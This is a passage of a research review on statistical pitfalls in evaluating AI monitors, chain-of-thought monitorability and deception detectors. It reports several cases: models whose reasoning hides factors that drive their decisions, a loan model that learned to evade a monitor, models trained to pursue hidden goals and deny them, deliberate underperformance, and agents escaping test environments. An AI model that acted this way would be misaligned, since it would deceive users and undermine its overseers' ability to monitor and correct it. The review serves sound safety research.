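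| Loans | 152 | 35–57% | 1–4 |
| University admissions | 79 | 78–87% | 0–4 |

The screen makes sense when searching for hidden influences, because it removes factors that the model routinely cites. It cannot show how many influences are hidden, since most of the admissions factors were never tested. The counts also cannot be used to rank models by bias. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden influences in admissions, but the screen had removed 87% of its factors because the model discusses them so freely. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the underlying biases still exist.

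The filters may also make influences look smaller than they usually are. The reported hidden influences change acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, living near the job changed the rate by 20 points, but it isn't in the results because the model cited it every time a decision changed. Whether an influence is hidden depends on the task as well as the model. English proficiency had a hidden effect of 2 to 5 points on loan decisions for three models, but in a hiring test its effect was over 21 points and the reasoning cited it in 79% of cases, so the filter removed it.

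Some of the pairs with different decisions would have differed by chance, as would some of the switched answers in a hint test. In the religion example, the reported effect and p-value imply roughly 350 such pairs, about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the other way. If chance explains the 130, it would explain a similar number of the 220, which is more than half of them. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of all these pairs, but the rate could be higher or lower among the pairs where religion changed the decision.

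Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether a result from hint tests holds for influences that nobody planted. Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models admitted the influence of artificial cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models on loan decisions, both built on the same base but only one trained to reason at length. They removed factors that a model's reasoning cited, which eliminated 97.0% of the factors with a significant effect for the reasoning model and 97.2% for the other, leaving three hidden influences for each. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one task, and a factor can pass the 30% mark for removal even if most responses don't mention it. Still, the reasoning model did not show the large advantage found with planted hints, so admission rates from hint tests are a poor guide to how often models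 disclose ordinary influences.

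## Selecting cases by difficulty or size of effect

Many evaluators who select questions on which a hint changed a model's answers also drop those where the change was small. Others select by difficulty, keeping tasks that a model cannot do without reasoning or prompts that earlier models got wrong. Studies of human overseers often fix the share of wrong outputs, which also affects difficulty because it determines how often the overseer has an error to find.

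### Why evaluators drop small effects

The total effect of a hint is the change in how often the model gives the hinted answer when the hint is added. The usual monitorability score divides by a quantity proportional to this effect, so it is unstable when the effect is close to zero. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 52 of 100 responses with the hint and 50 of 100 without it, and one response admits using the hint. The score is then 1 / (52 − 50), or 0.5, but it would be 1 if the model had given the hinted answer in 51 responses with the hint instead of 52.

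Bürger and colleagues give a second reason for excluding small effects, which would apply even with more data. Written reasoning cannot list every detail that played a part in an answer. A fact that changes the answer in 1% of runs may only have mattered in a few runs that were already close, and it seems unfair to mark the reasoning down for leaving it out. This is one reason they set a fixed threshold of 8 percentage points. They considered keeping every statistically significant effect instead, but a significant effect can still be too small to give a precise score.

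### The winner's curse

A threshold is a problem when the same responses are used to decide whether a question qualifies and to calculate its score. Suppose there are n responses with the hint and n without it. K₁ of those with the hint and K₀ of those without it give the hinted answer, and L of the K₁ admit using the hint. The estimated effect is (K₁ − K₀) / n, and the score, before it is capped at 1, simplifies to L / (K₁ − K₀). K₁ − K₀ therefore appears in both the effect compared with the threshold and the denominator of the score.

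Over many repetitions, the estimated effects average out to the true effect. The filter keeps only the estimates above the threshold, so those that pass average more than the true effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. The inflated effect is in the denominator of the monitorability score, so the score comes out too low.

Small samples make the problem severe. Take the earlier case of four responses with a hint and four without, where the model gives the hinted answer half the time either way and the true effect is zero. These are the positive results that chance can produce:

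| K₁ − K₀ | Chance | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56/256 = 21.9% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 28/256 = 10.9% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8/256 = 3.1% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1/256 = 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Any positive value | 93/256 = 36.3% | 0.38 on average |

The hint appears to raise the rate of the hinted answer by 38 points on the 36% of questions that pass a "positive effect" filter, even though it has no real effect. The filter also exaggerates small real effects. If the hint raises the rate from 50% to 60%, the question passes 48% of the time, and the average measured effect when it passes is 40 points instead of 10.

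These errors can make honest reasoning look evasive. For example, an evaluator might start with 100 questions on which the model always follows the hint, never gives that answer without it, and always says that it used the hint. Each scores 1. The evaluator then adds 100 questions like those in the table, where the hint has no effect and the reasoning rightly doesn't mention it. About 36 of these pass the filter, and each scores 0 for not mentioning the hint. The average falls from 1 to 100/136, or 0.74, even though the model hasn't concealed anything.

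Larger samples shrink the bias but do not remove it for effects near the threshold. With 1,000 responses of each kind, answer rates near 50% and a true effect of exactly 8 points, a question passes an 8-point threshold about half the time. When it passes, the measured effect averages 9.8 points, and a true score of 0.50 is measured as about 0.42.

### Choosing with one sample and scoring with another

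Like OpenAI, Bürger and colleagues avoid this by choosing cases with one batch of responses and scoring them with another, independent batch. A case that qualified through a lucky estimate in the first batch is no more likely than any other to get a lucky estimate in the second. Each batch has 1,000 responses with the attribute under test and 1,000 without it.

The size of the batches matters as much as the split. With 1,000 responses of each kind, an attribute with no effect passes the 8-point threshold at most about once in 5,500 times, but with 100 it could pass one time in seven. If the evaluator in the four-response example collected a second batch of the same size, the apparent effect would correctly average zero, but on 64% of the questions the second estimate would be zero or negative and the score would be undefined. Dropping those questions would mean using the same batch to both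 select and score questions, which would bring back the winner's curse.

Two smaller biases remain after the split. The score is a ratio of two noisy numbers, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. This slightly raises scores that are below 1, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The cap lowers scores when the true score is close to 1, because it limits overestimates but not underestimates.

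Bürger and colleagues also filtered cases to save computing time. Testing all 22 attributes in the thyroid dataset they used would take about 23 million responses from one model. They therefore began with only 200 responses without each attribute and dropped the attribute for that patient if the estimated effect was below 3 points. At worst, this wrongly discards 9% of the cases whose true effect is exactly 8 points. The 200 responses also count towards the final total, so the two batches are fully independent only if all 200 go into the first. Even with this filter, the experiments took about 5,000 hours on data-centre chips, and the largest model they could test has 31 billion parameters.

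### Sample sizes in other studies

The Beam report makes the same kind of split with only 30 responses of each kind. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a random 60% of each question's responses to decide whether the question qualifies and the other 40% to score it. A question needs only a positive effect in the 60% to qualify, so questions with weak or absent effects can still be included.

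Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, generated four responses to each question with a hint. Their appendix gives the number without a hint as four in one place and eight in another. They skip questions where the hint had no positive effect, and they don't mention using separate responses to select questions and to score them. Their hints point to wrong answers, which models seldom give without a hint, so fewer questions pass by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time with or without the hint, four responses of each kind show a positive effect 24% of the time, compared with 36% for an answer it gives half the time. But the questions that pass this way still show an average effect of 29 points. Xiong and colleagues also leave out any test set whose overall effect is below 5%, which removes sets where hints rarely work but not individual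 questions that passed by chance.

This could affect one of their main findings. As training made the models' output less random, monitorability tended to rise. For one model on medical questions, the correlation between randomness and monitorability was about −0.82. Xiong and colleagues think a model with a narrower range of reasoning patterns is easier to monitor. The filter may also explain part of the rise. A model that answers more consistently produces fewer positive effects by chance, so fewer questions with useless hints enter the average and lower it. Scoring the same checkpoints on a second batch of responses would help separate the two explanations.

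Splitting also doesn't ensure that two models face the same questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason more briefly and compared them with the originals. On medical questions with a misleading remark about what colleagues believe, the effect of the remark on Qwen3-4B rose from 0.21 to 0.31 after the strictest training. Some questions therefore probably qualify for the trained model but not for the original. Across this cue and a similar one, the model's monitorability fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Part of that fall could come from the change in questions, and comparing the two models only on questions that qualify for both would show how much. A trained version of Olmo3-7B had no qualifying questions for one of the cues, so it has no score.

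A monitor should also be tuned and tested on separate samples. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used validation data to choose the threshold at which its monitor raises a flag, then kept that threshold for all 32,222 test queries. Choosing the threshold on the test queries would have favoured one that happened to suit those queries.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Many monitoring failures occur on questions that a model could have answered without writing out its reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that these failures are weak evidence about harder tasks. On an easy question, the written reasoning may only justify an answer that the model has already computed internally. If the model must write out its reasoning to do the task, a monitor can read the computation that leads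 to the answer.

Their experiments tested whether a model could hide its reasoning about a given topic on tasks it could not solve without that reasoning. Bürger and colleagues describe the measured monitorability as perfect or close to it, and count this work as one of only two earlier studies that demonstrably used such tasks.

Bürger and colleagues then looked for failures on such tasks. They gave models three hard classification problems: diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions, diagnosing one of 48 diseases from a patient interview, and guessing which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competes in. To measure the influence of one fact, such as a patient's sex, they deleted the sentence stating it and compared how often the model answered correctly with and without it. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly when made to answer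 immediately.

For Qwen3-8B on the thyroid problem, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either one as an influence, and both monitorability scores were close to zero. Sex and age also had low scores on the patient interviews. Two other attributes, a family history of anaemia and the host city of the Games, scored below 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

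Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model needed its reasoning for the rest of the diagnosis and added the effect of the patient's sex at the end. For each case, they took 1,000 chains of reasoning written without the attribute, stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the attribute while keeping the model's internal record of the reasoning fixed. If the attribute could affect the answer separately from the reasoning, this late insertion should have changed the answers about as much as including it from the start. The effect was only about 7% as large for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence passed through the reasoning without being stated there.

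The two sets of results conflict only if "necessary" means the same thing in both. A model may need hundreds of words to diagnose a thyroid condition without needing a sentence about the patient's sex, because sex can slightly shift many steps that are mainly about something else. In the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, the model probably needed most of its reasoning for the very thing it had to hide. Bürger and colleagues think it "very likely" that those tasks required a run of consecutive steps about the hidden matter, and they expect monitoring to succeed when that run is long enough. This could plausibly reconcile the results, but nobody has yet tested it by lengthening the run while keeping the rest of the task the same.

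Filters also limit what each result can support. The thyroid scores cover only correct answers, effects above 8 points, and attributes that qualified for more than five patients in a diagnostic class. A few solid counterexamples from this sample can refute the claim that necessary reasoning is always monitorable, but the sample cannot show how common such failures are. Some of the failures may also be harmless. For example, normal ranges for laboratory values can differ between men and women, and a model might apply the right range without saying so.

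Difficulty alone is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a task requires reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder tasks. Scores fell as logic puzzles grew larger, and were lower on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, than on easier science questions from MMLU. This appears to contradict Emmons and colleagues' prediction, but the test used misleading hints, and copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning however hard the question is. When Bürger and colleagues tried hinted questions on Qwen3-8B, none met their standard for necessary reasoning, for the same reason: the model could give the hinted answer straight away. Chance may also contribute to Xiong and colleagues' result, since if a model answers hard questions less consistently, more ineffective hints will pass a filter based on a few responses.

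### Test sets built from past failures

A developer improving a monitor will want to test the new version on the cases the old one missed. Suppose the old monitor catches each problem with a probability of 80%, regardless of the details of the case. If the developer runs an equally good new monitor on the old one's misses, it will catch about 80% of them, compared with 0% for the old one. This apparent improvement is entirely regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to give a more ordinary result the next time. Running the old monitor again on the same cases would reveal this, because it would also catch about 80%.

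Some real misses are bad luck and others come from lasting weaknesses, and only the second kind persists on a new attempt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about this mixture in *Humanity's First Exam*, though they test models rather than monitors. Their benchmark contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into families of one original and three variants. They kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied the same rule to variants, using seven models. They later removed one variant from each family, choosing one with a quality problem if there was one, and otherwise a redundant variant that models passed most often.

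Such a filter admits many prompts that models nearly always answer correctly. If each of the five models has a 5% chance of failing any given attempt, a prompt has a 64% chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts. Among the prompts that passed, the failure rate would be 7.8% in the attempts used for selection and 5% in new attempts.

Kelly and colleagues avoid this error in their main results by collecting new responses from 18 models, none of which was on either panel. Sixteen of the models were released after the prompts were finished. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On average, they had an 86% chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts.

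Many of the remaining failures came from prompts that were consistently hard. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on that stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right. Models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed responses.

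But even with new responses, the prompts are still unrepresentative. A 3% failure rate here applies to simple prompts that some model had already failed in mid-2026, and the rate on all simple prompts is probably lower. The 73% share of wrong answers that involved visual perception also depends on which prompts passed the filter, and 58% of those include an image. Kelly and colleagues found that original prompts and variants were about equally difficult, but this doesn't show that the filter was harmless, because both had to pass a filter. Unfiltered variants would make a better comparison.

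The human accuracy figure is more exposed to regression to the mean. Four people attempted each original prompt, and Kelly and colleagues kept those that at least three of them solved. Accuracy was 80.3% on all 315 candidates and 90.8% on the 136 that passed this filter and a check for flaws. The second figure comes from the same answers that decided which prompts to keep, so it could not have been below 75%. If each person had an 80% chance of solving each prompt, the filter alone would have raised the measured accuracy to 87.5%. Four new people would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the final prompts. Kelly and colleagues sensibly use the human results for all 315 when comparing which categories people and models find difficult.

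Computer vision researchers made the same mistake when they built ImageNet-v2, a replication of the large labelled photograph collection ImageNet, to check how well image classifiers performed on new pictures. To make the new pictures as difficult as the originals, they matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agreed that a picture matched its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), by Engstrom and colleagues, pointed out that nobody can measure this frequency exactly, and that matching on a noisy measurement biases the new dataset.

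In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 pictures, each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the label for 900 ambiguous pictures and a 90% chance for the other 100. Ten annotators look at each picture, and the researchers keep those for which exactly eight choose the label. They keep about 109 of the ambiguous pictures and 19 of the clearer ones. All of these have a measured frequency of 80%, but their true average is 65%, because most are ambiguous pictures that scored high by chance. If the original collection came from a pool with clearer pictures, the replication would be harder even though the measured frequencies matched, and classifiers would seem to generalise worse than they do.

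Tests built from failures are still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a specific fault is gone. To estimate how often a system fails in use, an evaluator also needs cases chosen without regard to past results.

### Balanced samples in studies of human oversight

Researchers studying human overseers often show them equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Wrong outputs may be rare in practice, so this lets researchers measure error detection with far fewer cases. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample needs about 1,000 outputs to include 50 wrong ones, while a balanced sample needs only 100.

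The cost is that the balanced set can reverse the verdict on whether an explanation helps. Suppose an explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that people detect from 60% to 70%, but also makes them more suspicious, so that they accept 92% of right outputs instead of 95%:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
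| 50% | 77.5% | 81.0% | +3.5 |
| 5% | 93.25% | 90.9% | −2.35 |

People behave the same way in both rows. When 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the explanation helps people catch 5 more wrong outputs but also leads them to reject 28 or 29 more correct ones. It improves accuracy only if more than 3/13, or 23%, of outputs are wrong.

The explanation can still be worth using even if it lowers accuracy, because the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. With 5% of outputs wrong, it is worth using if missing a wrong output does more than 5.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for code that could damage a system, but less so for a spelling correction. If a study reports the two error rates separately, readers can redo this calculation with their own share of wrong outputs and their own estimates of harm, though they have to assume that the error rates would stay the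 same. People may be more alert when they find an error in every second output than when they find one in twenty, so a long run with few errors is a useful check on that assumption.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports how the benefit of AI help depends on whether the AI is right. The study recruited more than 420 people online to answer questions on subjects including factual knowledge, long documents and deception, and compared them with GPT-5-mini. For 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, people could see its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 of these questions set aside for testing, this help raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%.

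The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The AI was right on 37.7% of the questions, and at that rate the two gains average 9.9 points. If the AI had been right on 68.9%, as it was on the full test set, the same gains would average 13.6 points. This figure is only an illustration, because people may already do well on questions that are easy for the AI and have less to gain. Both estimated gains are positive, so in this study changing the mix of correct and incorrect AI answers changes the size of the average benefit but does not reverse it.

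The choice of low-confidence questions matters more for the comparison with the AI itself. Xu and colleagues tested the help only on questions where the AI was unsure, so the near-tie they found, 38.3% for people with help and 37.7% for the AI alone, applies to those questions. Over all 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and unassisted people 49.9%. When they combined human and AI answers across the full set, choosing between them according to how confident each was, the best result was 69.3%, 0.4 points better than the AI alone.

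## Dropping cases where labels are unclear or raters disagree

To score a detector, evaluators need the right answer for each case. For properties such as deception or toxicity, they usually get it from human raters or a labelling model. If the raters disagree or the labelling model is unsure, evaluators often drop the case, so the score covers only cases with clear labels.

Suppose a detector is right on 95% of 80 clear cases and 55% of 20 unclear ones. It gets 76 + 11 = 87 of the 100 right, but an evaluator who drops the unclear cases reports 95%, a selection gap of 8 points. Clarity probably affects both whether a case is kept and whether the detector gets it right, since a lie that is obvious to raters is often easy for the detector to classify.

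The 55% is harder to interpret than the 95%. Suppose the evaluator labelled the unclear cases by a majority vote of three raters, and 60% of all possible raters would call each of these cases deceptive. Three raters picked at random would reach a majority for "deceptive" about 65% of the time, so a detector that always matched the majority view of all possible raters would score about 65% on these cases. The 87% therefore depends partly on which raters the evaluator asked, and isn't simply the true score that the filter hid.

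### Why raters disagree

Sometimes a rater makes a mistake, such as missing a line in a long transcript. The case still has a correct label, and more raters will usually find it. Dropping the case saves money, but it biases the detector's score if raters make more mistakes on cases that are also hard for the detector.

In other cases a right label exists but the raters can't see what determines it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny having this goal. The model behaves normally with free users. The same denial is therefore false when made to a business customer and true when made to a free user, and a rater who didn't know about the training could not label either one. Raters would need the training record, and adding more of them would not make up for its absence.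 Cases without such a record still belong in the target population, because whether the model is lying doesn't depend on anyone having the record.

Finally, more than one label may be reasonable even for a careful and fully informed rater. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls this indeterminacy and gives two sources. An instruction can be ambiguous because there is too little context to show what the speaker meant, and adding context may settle the label. A concept such as "stereotype" can also be too vague, in which case a sharper definition may help.

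Evaluators can justifiably leave a case out of an accuracy score only if its correct label is still indeterminate after such repairs, because the detector then has no right answer to match. The detector will still meet such cases in use, so evaluators should report how many they left out and how often the detector flagged them. Filtering on disagreement alone removes all three kinds of case without distinguishing them.

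### Why clear examples of deception are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the clear cases they need to test detectors of strategic deception. They define this as an AI system systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. A test requires examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. Otherwise, when the detector's output doesn't match the label, researchers can't tell which is wrong. But the right label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from what it says.

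One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned that whining gets it let out. Only behaviour like a poker player's bluff, chosen for what the opponent will believe, is strategic. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It might have planned this or acquired a habit. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes.

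Role-play also makes it hard to label a response as dishonest. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller-like scene, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that the documents were safe. This response would count as dishonest under MASK, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked four Google models how plausible such prompts were, all but Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than real system prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the doubt.

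In an early version of another test, a user said that the correct answer would help build a bioweapon and asked for the answer as a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it was trying to obstruct the user. The explanation makes it unlikely that the model was trying to deceive the user.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. It did not keep this up when the prompt told it only to *pretend*. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false statements were honest mistakes.

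They consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish what it believes, and role-play is still ambiguous |
| Take the labels from the chain of thought | Deception that the model doesn't write about gets the label "honest" |
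| Train a known belief into a model | Researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief, and training may produce only a reflex |
| Study deception that arises naturally | Natural behaviour has more competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple deception also work on strategic deception | They may, but testing this requires the missing examples |

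Taking labels from the chain of thought also filters the cases. If every example of deception includes a written plan to deceive, a detector that only recognises such plans can get a perfect score.

The doubt about natural examples is now somewhat dated. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, hacked organisations or tried to mislead people. Researchers can study these incidents, but they still have to work out what the agents believed and intended. For some purposes, it also matters less whether an agent misled a user strategically or by reflex, since the user is misled either way. Smith and colleagues accept this, but think developers can find and fix most misleading reflexes with ordinary tests, which a strategic deceiver might try to subvert.

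### What two deception scores cover

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the first workaround and tried to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

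One of their tests uses 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded every answer from 0 (fully truthful) to 100 (maximally deceptive). The researchers counted grades above 90 as lies and grades below 10 as honest, and dropped the rest. On five of the six models, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 98%. These scores cover only 8% to 19% of each model's answers.

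The judge's instructions define the grade as how deceptive an answer is. Grades from 71 to 90 are for "strongly deceptive" answers, which present the government's line as confirmed truth and dismiss well-documented allegations. The filter therefore removes many less extreme lies along with the ambiguous answers. The paper instead describes the grade as the judge's confidence that an answer contains a falsehood, which would make this a filter on unclear labels.

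For Kimi K3, the largest model in the test, the judge labeled 69% of answers deceptive but scored only 10.4% of all answers above 90, so about 85% of the deceptive answers were dropped. At most 9% of the model's answers counted as honest. AUROC compares lies with honest answers in pairs, and these shares imply that the reported figure covers less than 5% of the possible pairs.

The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model. They may therefore differ from the lies in topic, which could affect the probe's score. The researchers did not train the probes on these questions, which makes this problem less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

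The result is good evidence that probes can separate flagrant lies from frank answers. A developer would also want to know how well they work on the answers in between. The judge has already graded those answers, so the researchers could show how the probes' scores change across the whole scale.

A second test uses eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, including the Bird Labs model. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. One judge labelled the answers, and another model read the chain of thought for signs of the hidden goal. The researchers kept a lie only if this second model flagged it, and an honest denial only if it did not. In one version, in which each model had just been given a chance to show its hidden behaviour, they kept 509 to 1,006 transcripts per model out of 1,616 to 2,271. They dropped some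 transcripts because the two labellers disagreed, and others because the model had not shown the behaviour or did not lie about it.

Because of this filter, every lie that counted came with reasoning that revealed the model's goal. The researchers removed that reasoning from the transcripts before applying the probes, so the probes could not just detect its text. But the scores still don't cover lies that a model tells without first stating its goal, which Smith and colleagues expect to become more common.

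The weakest result shows how hard it is to tell whether the detector or the label is wrong. One model had learned to answer maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and to deny underperforming. The main type of probe had an AUROC of only 63% on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had this goal, in which case its denials were not really lies. When the transcript included an example of the model's own behaviour, the AUROC rose to 93%. A separate tool for reading internal activity also did worst on this model.

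Their explanation is plausible, but the example may have made the lie easier to detect for other reasons, and it raised the score on all eight models. They kept the 63% in their results, so readers can judge for themselves. If researchers could explain away every miss by questioning the label, no result would count against the detector. Testing the model's beliefs before seeing the probe's scores would give stronger evidence.

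### Errors that survive a sceptical panel

Filtering by agreement can also change which kinds of error evaluators count. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from the audio or transcript of a medical consultation. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. A language model then searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to review.

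Two models from different developers then reviewed each candidate, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. An error counted if both accepted it, or if they disagreed and a third model accepted it. Only 618 survived, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Candidates | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
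| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Information in the wrong section | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Something planned or possible recorded as fact | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |
| All kinds, including those not shown | 5,898 | 618 | 10.5% |

A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. As a result, wrong doses and values made up 1.9% of the candidate errors but 6.0% of the verified ones, while omissions fell from 21.8% to 12.6%. Errors that need judgement can be serious. In one, a note recorded a heart test as done when the clinic had yet to book it. Fox and colleagues found 46 verified errors in two groups of this kind, and 44 of them were graded critical.

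However, so few errors survived mainly because the researchers had told the models to reject whatever they could defensibly reject, not because the models had to agree. On a sample of 1,295 candidates, the stricter of the two models accepted 9.3% by itself and the full panel accepted 10.3%. When the researchers told the same model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it accepted 79.0%. For information in the wrong section, the rate rose from the panel's 4.3% to 88.5%. A statement that two reviewers agreed therefore means little without the instructions they followed.

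Human judgement does not settle which standard is right. Two clinicians saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which ten clinicians reached only fair agreement about whether flagged errors were genuine.

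### Keeping the unclear cases

The simplest alternative to dropping unclear cases is to report results by level of agreement. In the first example, the report would give 95% accuracy on the 80 clear cases and 55% on the 20 unclear ones. A reader who expects half of all cases to be unclear can then estimate an overall accuracy of 75%, assuming that the detector's accuracy stays the same within each group and that the labels come from the same process.

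Evaluators can also report worst-case bounds, which here put the detector's accuracy between 76% and 96%. They can calculate similar bounds for the share of candidates in the scribe study that are real errors. Both reviewers accepted 423 of the 5,898 candidates and disagreed on 812, so the share is between 7.2% and 20.9%, depending on how the disagreements are resolved. Dropping the disagreements would give 8.3%. This range applies only to the strict instruction, and the lenient one gave a figure far above that range.

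A third option is to score the detector against the distribution of ratings. If 60 of 100 raters call a comment toxic, the target is 0.6. A detector that outputs 0.6 then has no error, and one that outputs 1 has a squared error of 0.16. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues proposed another way to keep disagreement in the score, which was to compare classifiers with the stable opinions of individual raters instead of a single majority label.

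This takes several ratings per case. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated decisions about whether to allow or suppress a model's outputs. For 30% of outputs, the decision based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population of raters.

Even a complete distribution of ratings can mislead if each rater has to choose a single answer. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think either would do. If the 40 all choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, 30% of the ratings are "toxic". If they all choose "toxic", 70% are. A language model could therefore match people exactly on which answers are reasonable and still seem to disagree with them, just because it picks the other label when either would do. Guerdan and colleagues suggest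 asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. 70 of the 100 would then include "toxic", whichever label the 40 would have picked if forced.

The difference can change which judge an evaluator picks. Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Each rater had given only one answer, so the researchers tried different assumptions about how many of those who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. When they assumed none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. When they assumed 40% would, Sonnet matched on 42% and Mistral on 100%. The usual agreement measure ranked Sonnet higher in both cases, because it ignores answers that raters considered reasonable but did not choose.

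The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Standard validation, which forces raters to choose one answer, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using all the answers that raters found reasonable. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option for raters who found both answers reasonable was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without that option.

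## Judging features by their strongest examples and best scores

A feature in a language model may be active on thousands of passages, so researchers who want to say what it represents have to choose which passages to look at. They usually choose the ones that activate it most, and some then study only the features whose descriptions score best.

### How a feature gets its description

Many of the features researchers describe come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of thousands or millions. There are far too many features to describe by hand. A typical automated method runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and asks a language model what those passages have in common. A second language model, or the same one in a new conversation,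 then tests the description on new passages.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026), which introduces a language model designed to have interpretable neurons, follows this method. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the passages that activated it most strongly, then classified 20 new passages for each neuron. Ten of these passages did not activate the neuron and ten did, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. The average accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 56.5% to 66.7% for three conventional models and 50% for guessing.

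### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Suppose a describer labels two features "dogs". The first is active on only some passages about dogs, and the second on passages about any animal. Out of 1,000 passages, 100 are about dogs, 200 about other animals and 700 about something else:

| | First feature: dogs | First feature: not dogs | Second feature: dogs | Second feature: not dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
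| Active | 30 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Silent | 70 | 900 | 0 | 700 |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a description as a prediction that the feature will be active wherever the concept appears. Recall is then the share of active passages that fit the description, and precision is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the feature. The label "dogs" has a recall of 100% (30/30) and a precision of 30% (30/100) for the first feature, and a recall of 33% (100/300) and a precision of 100% for the second.

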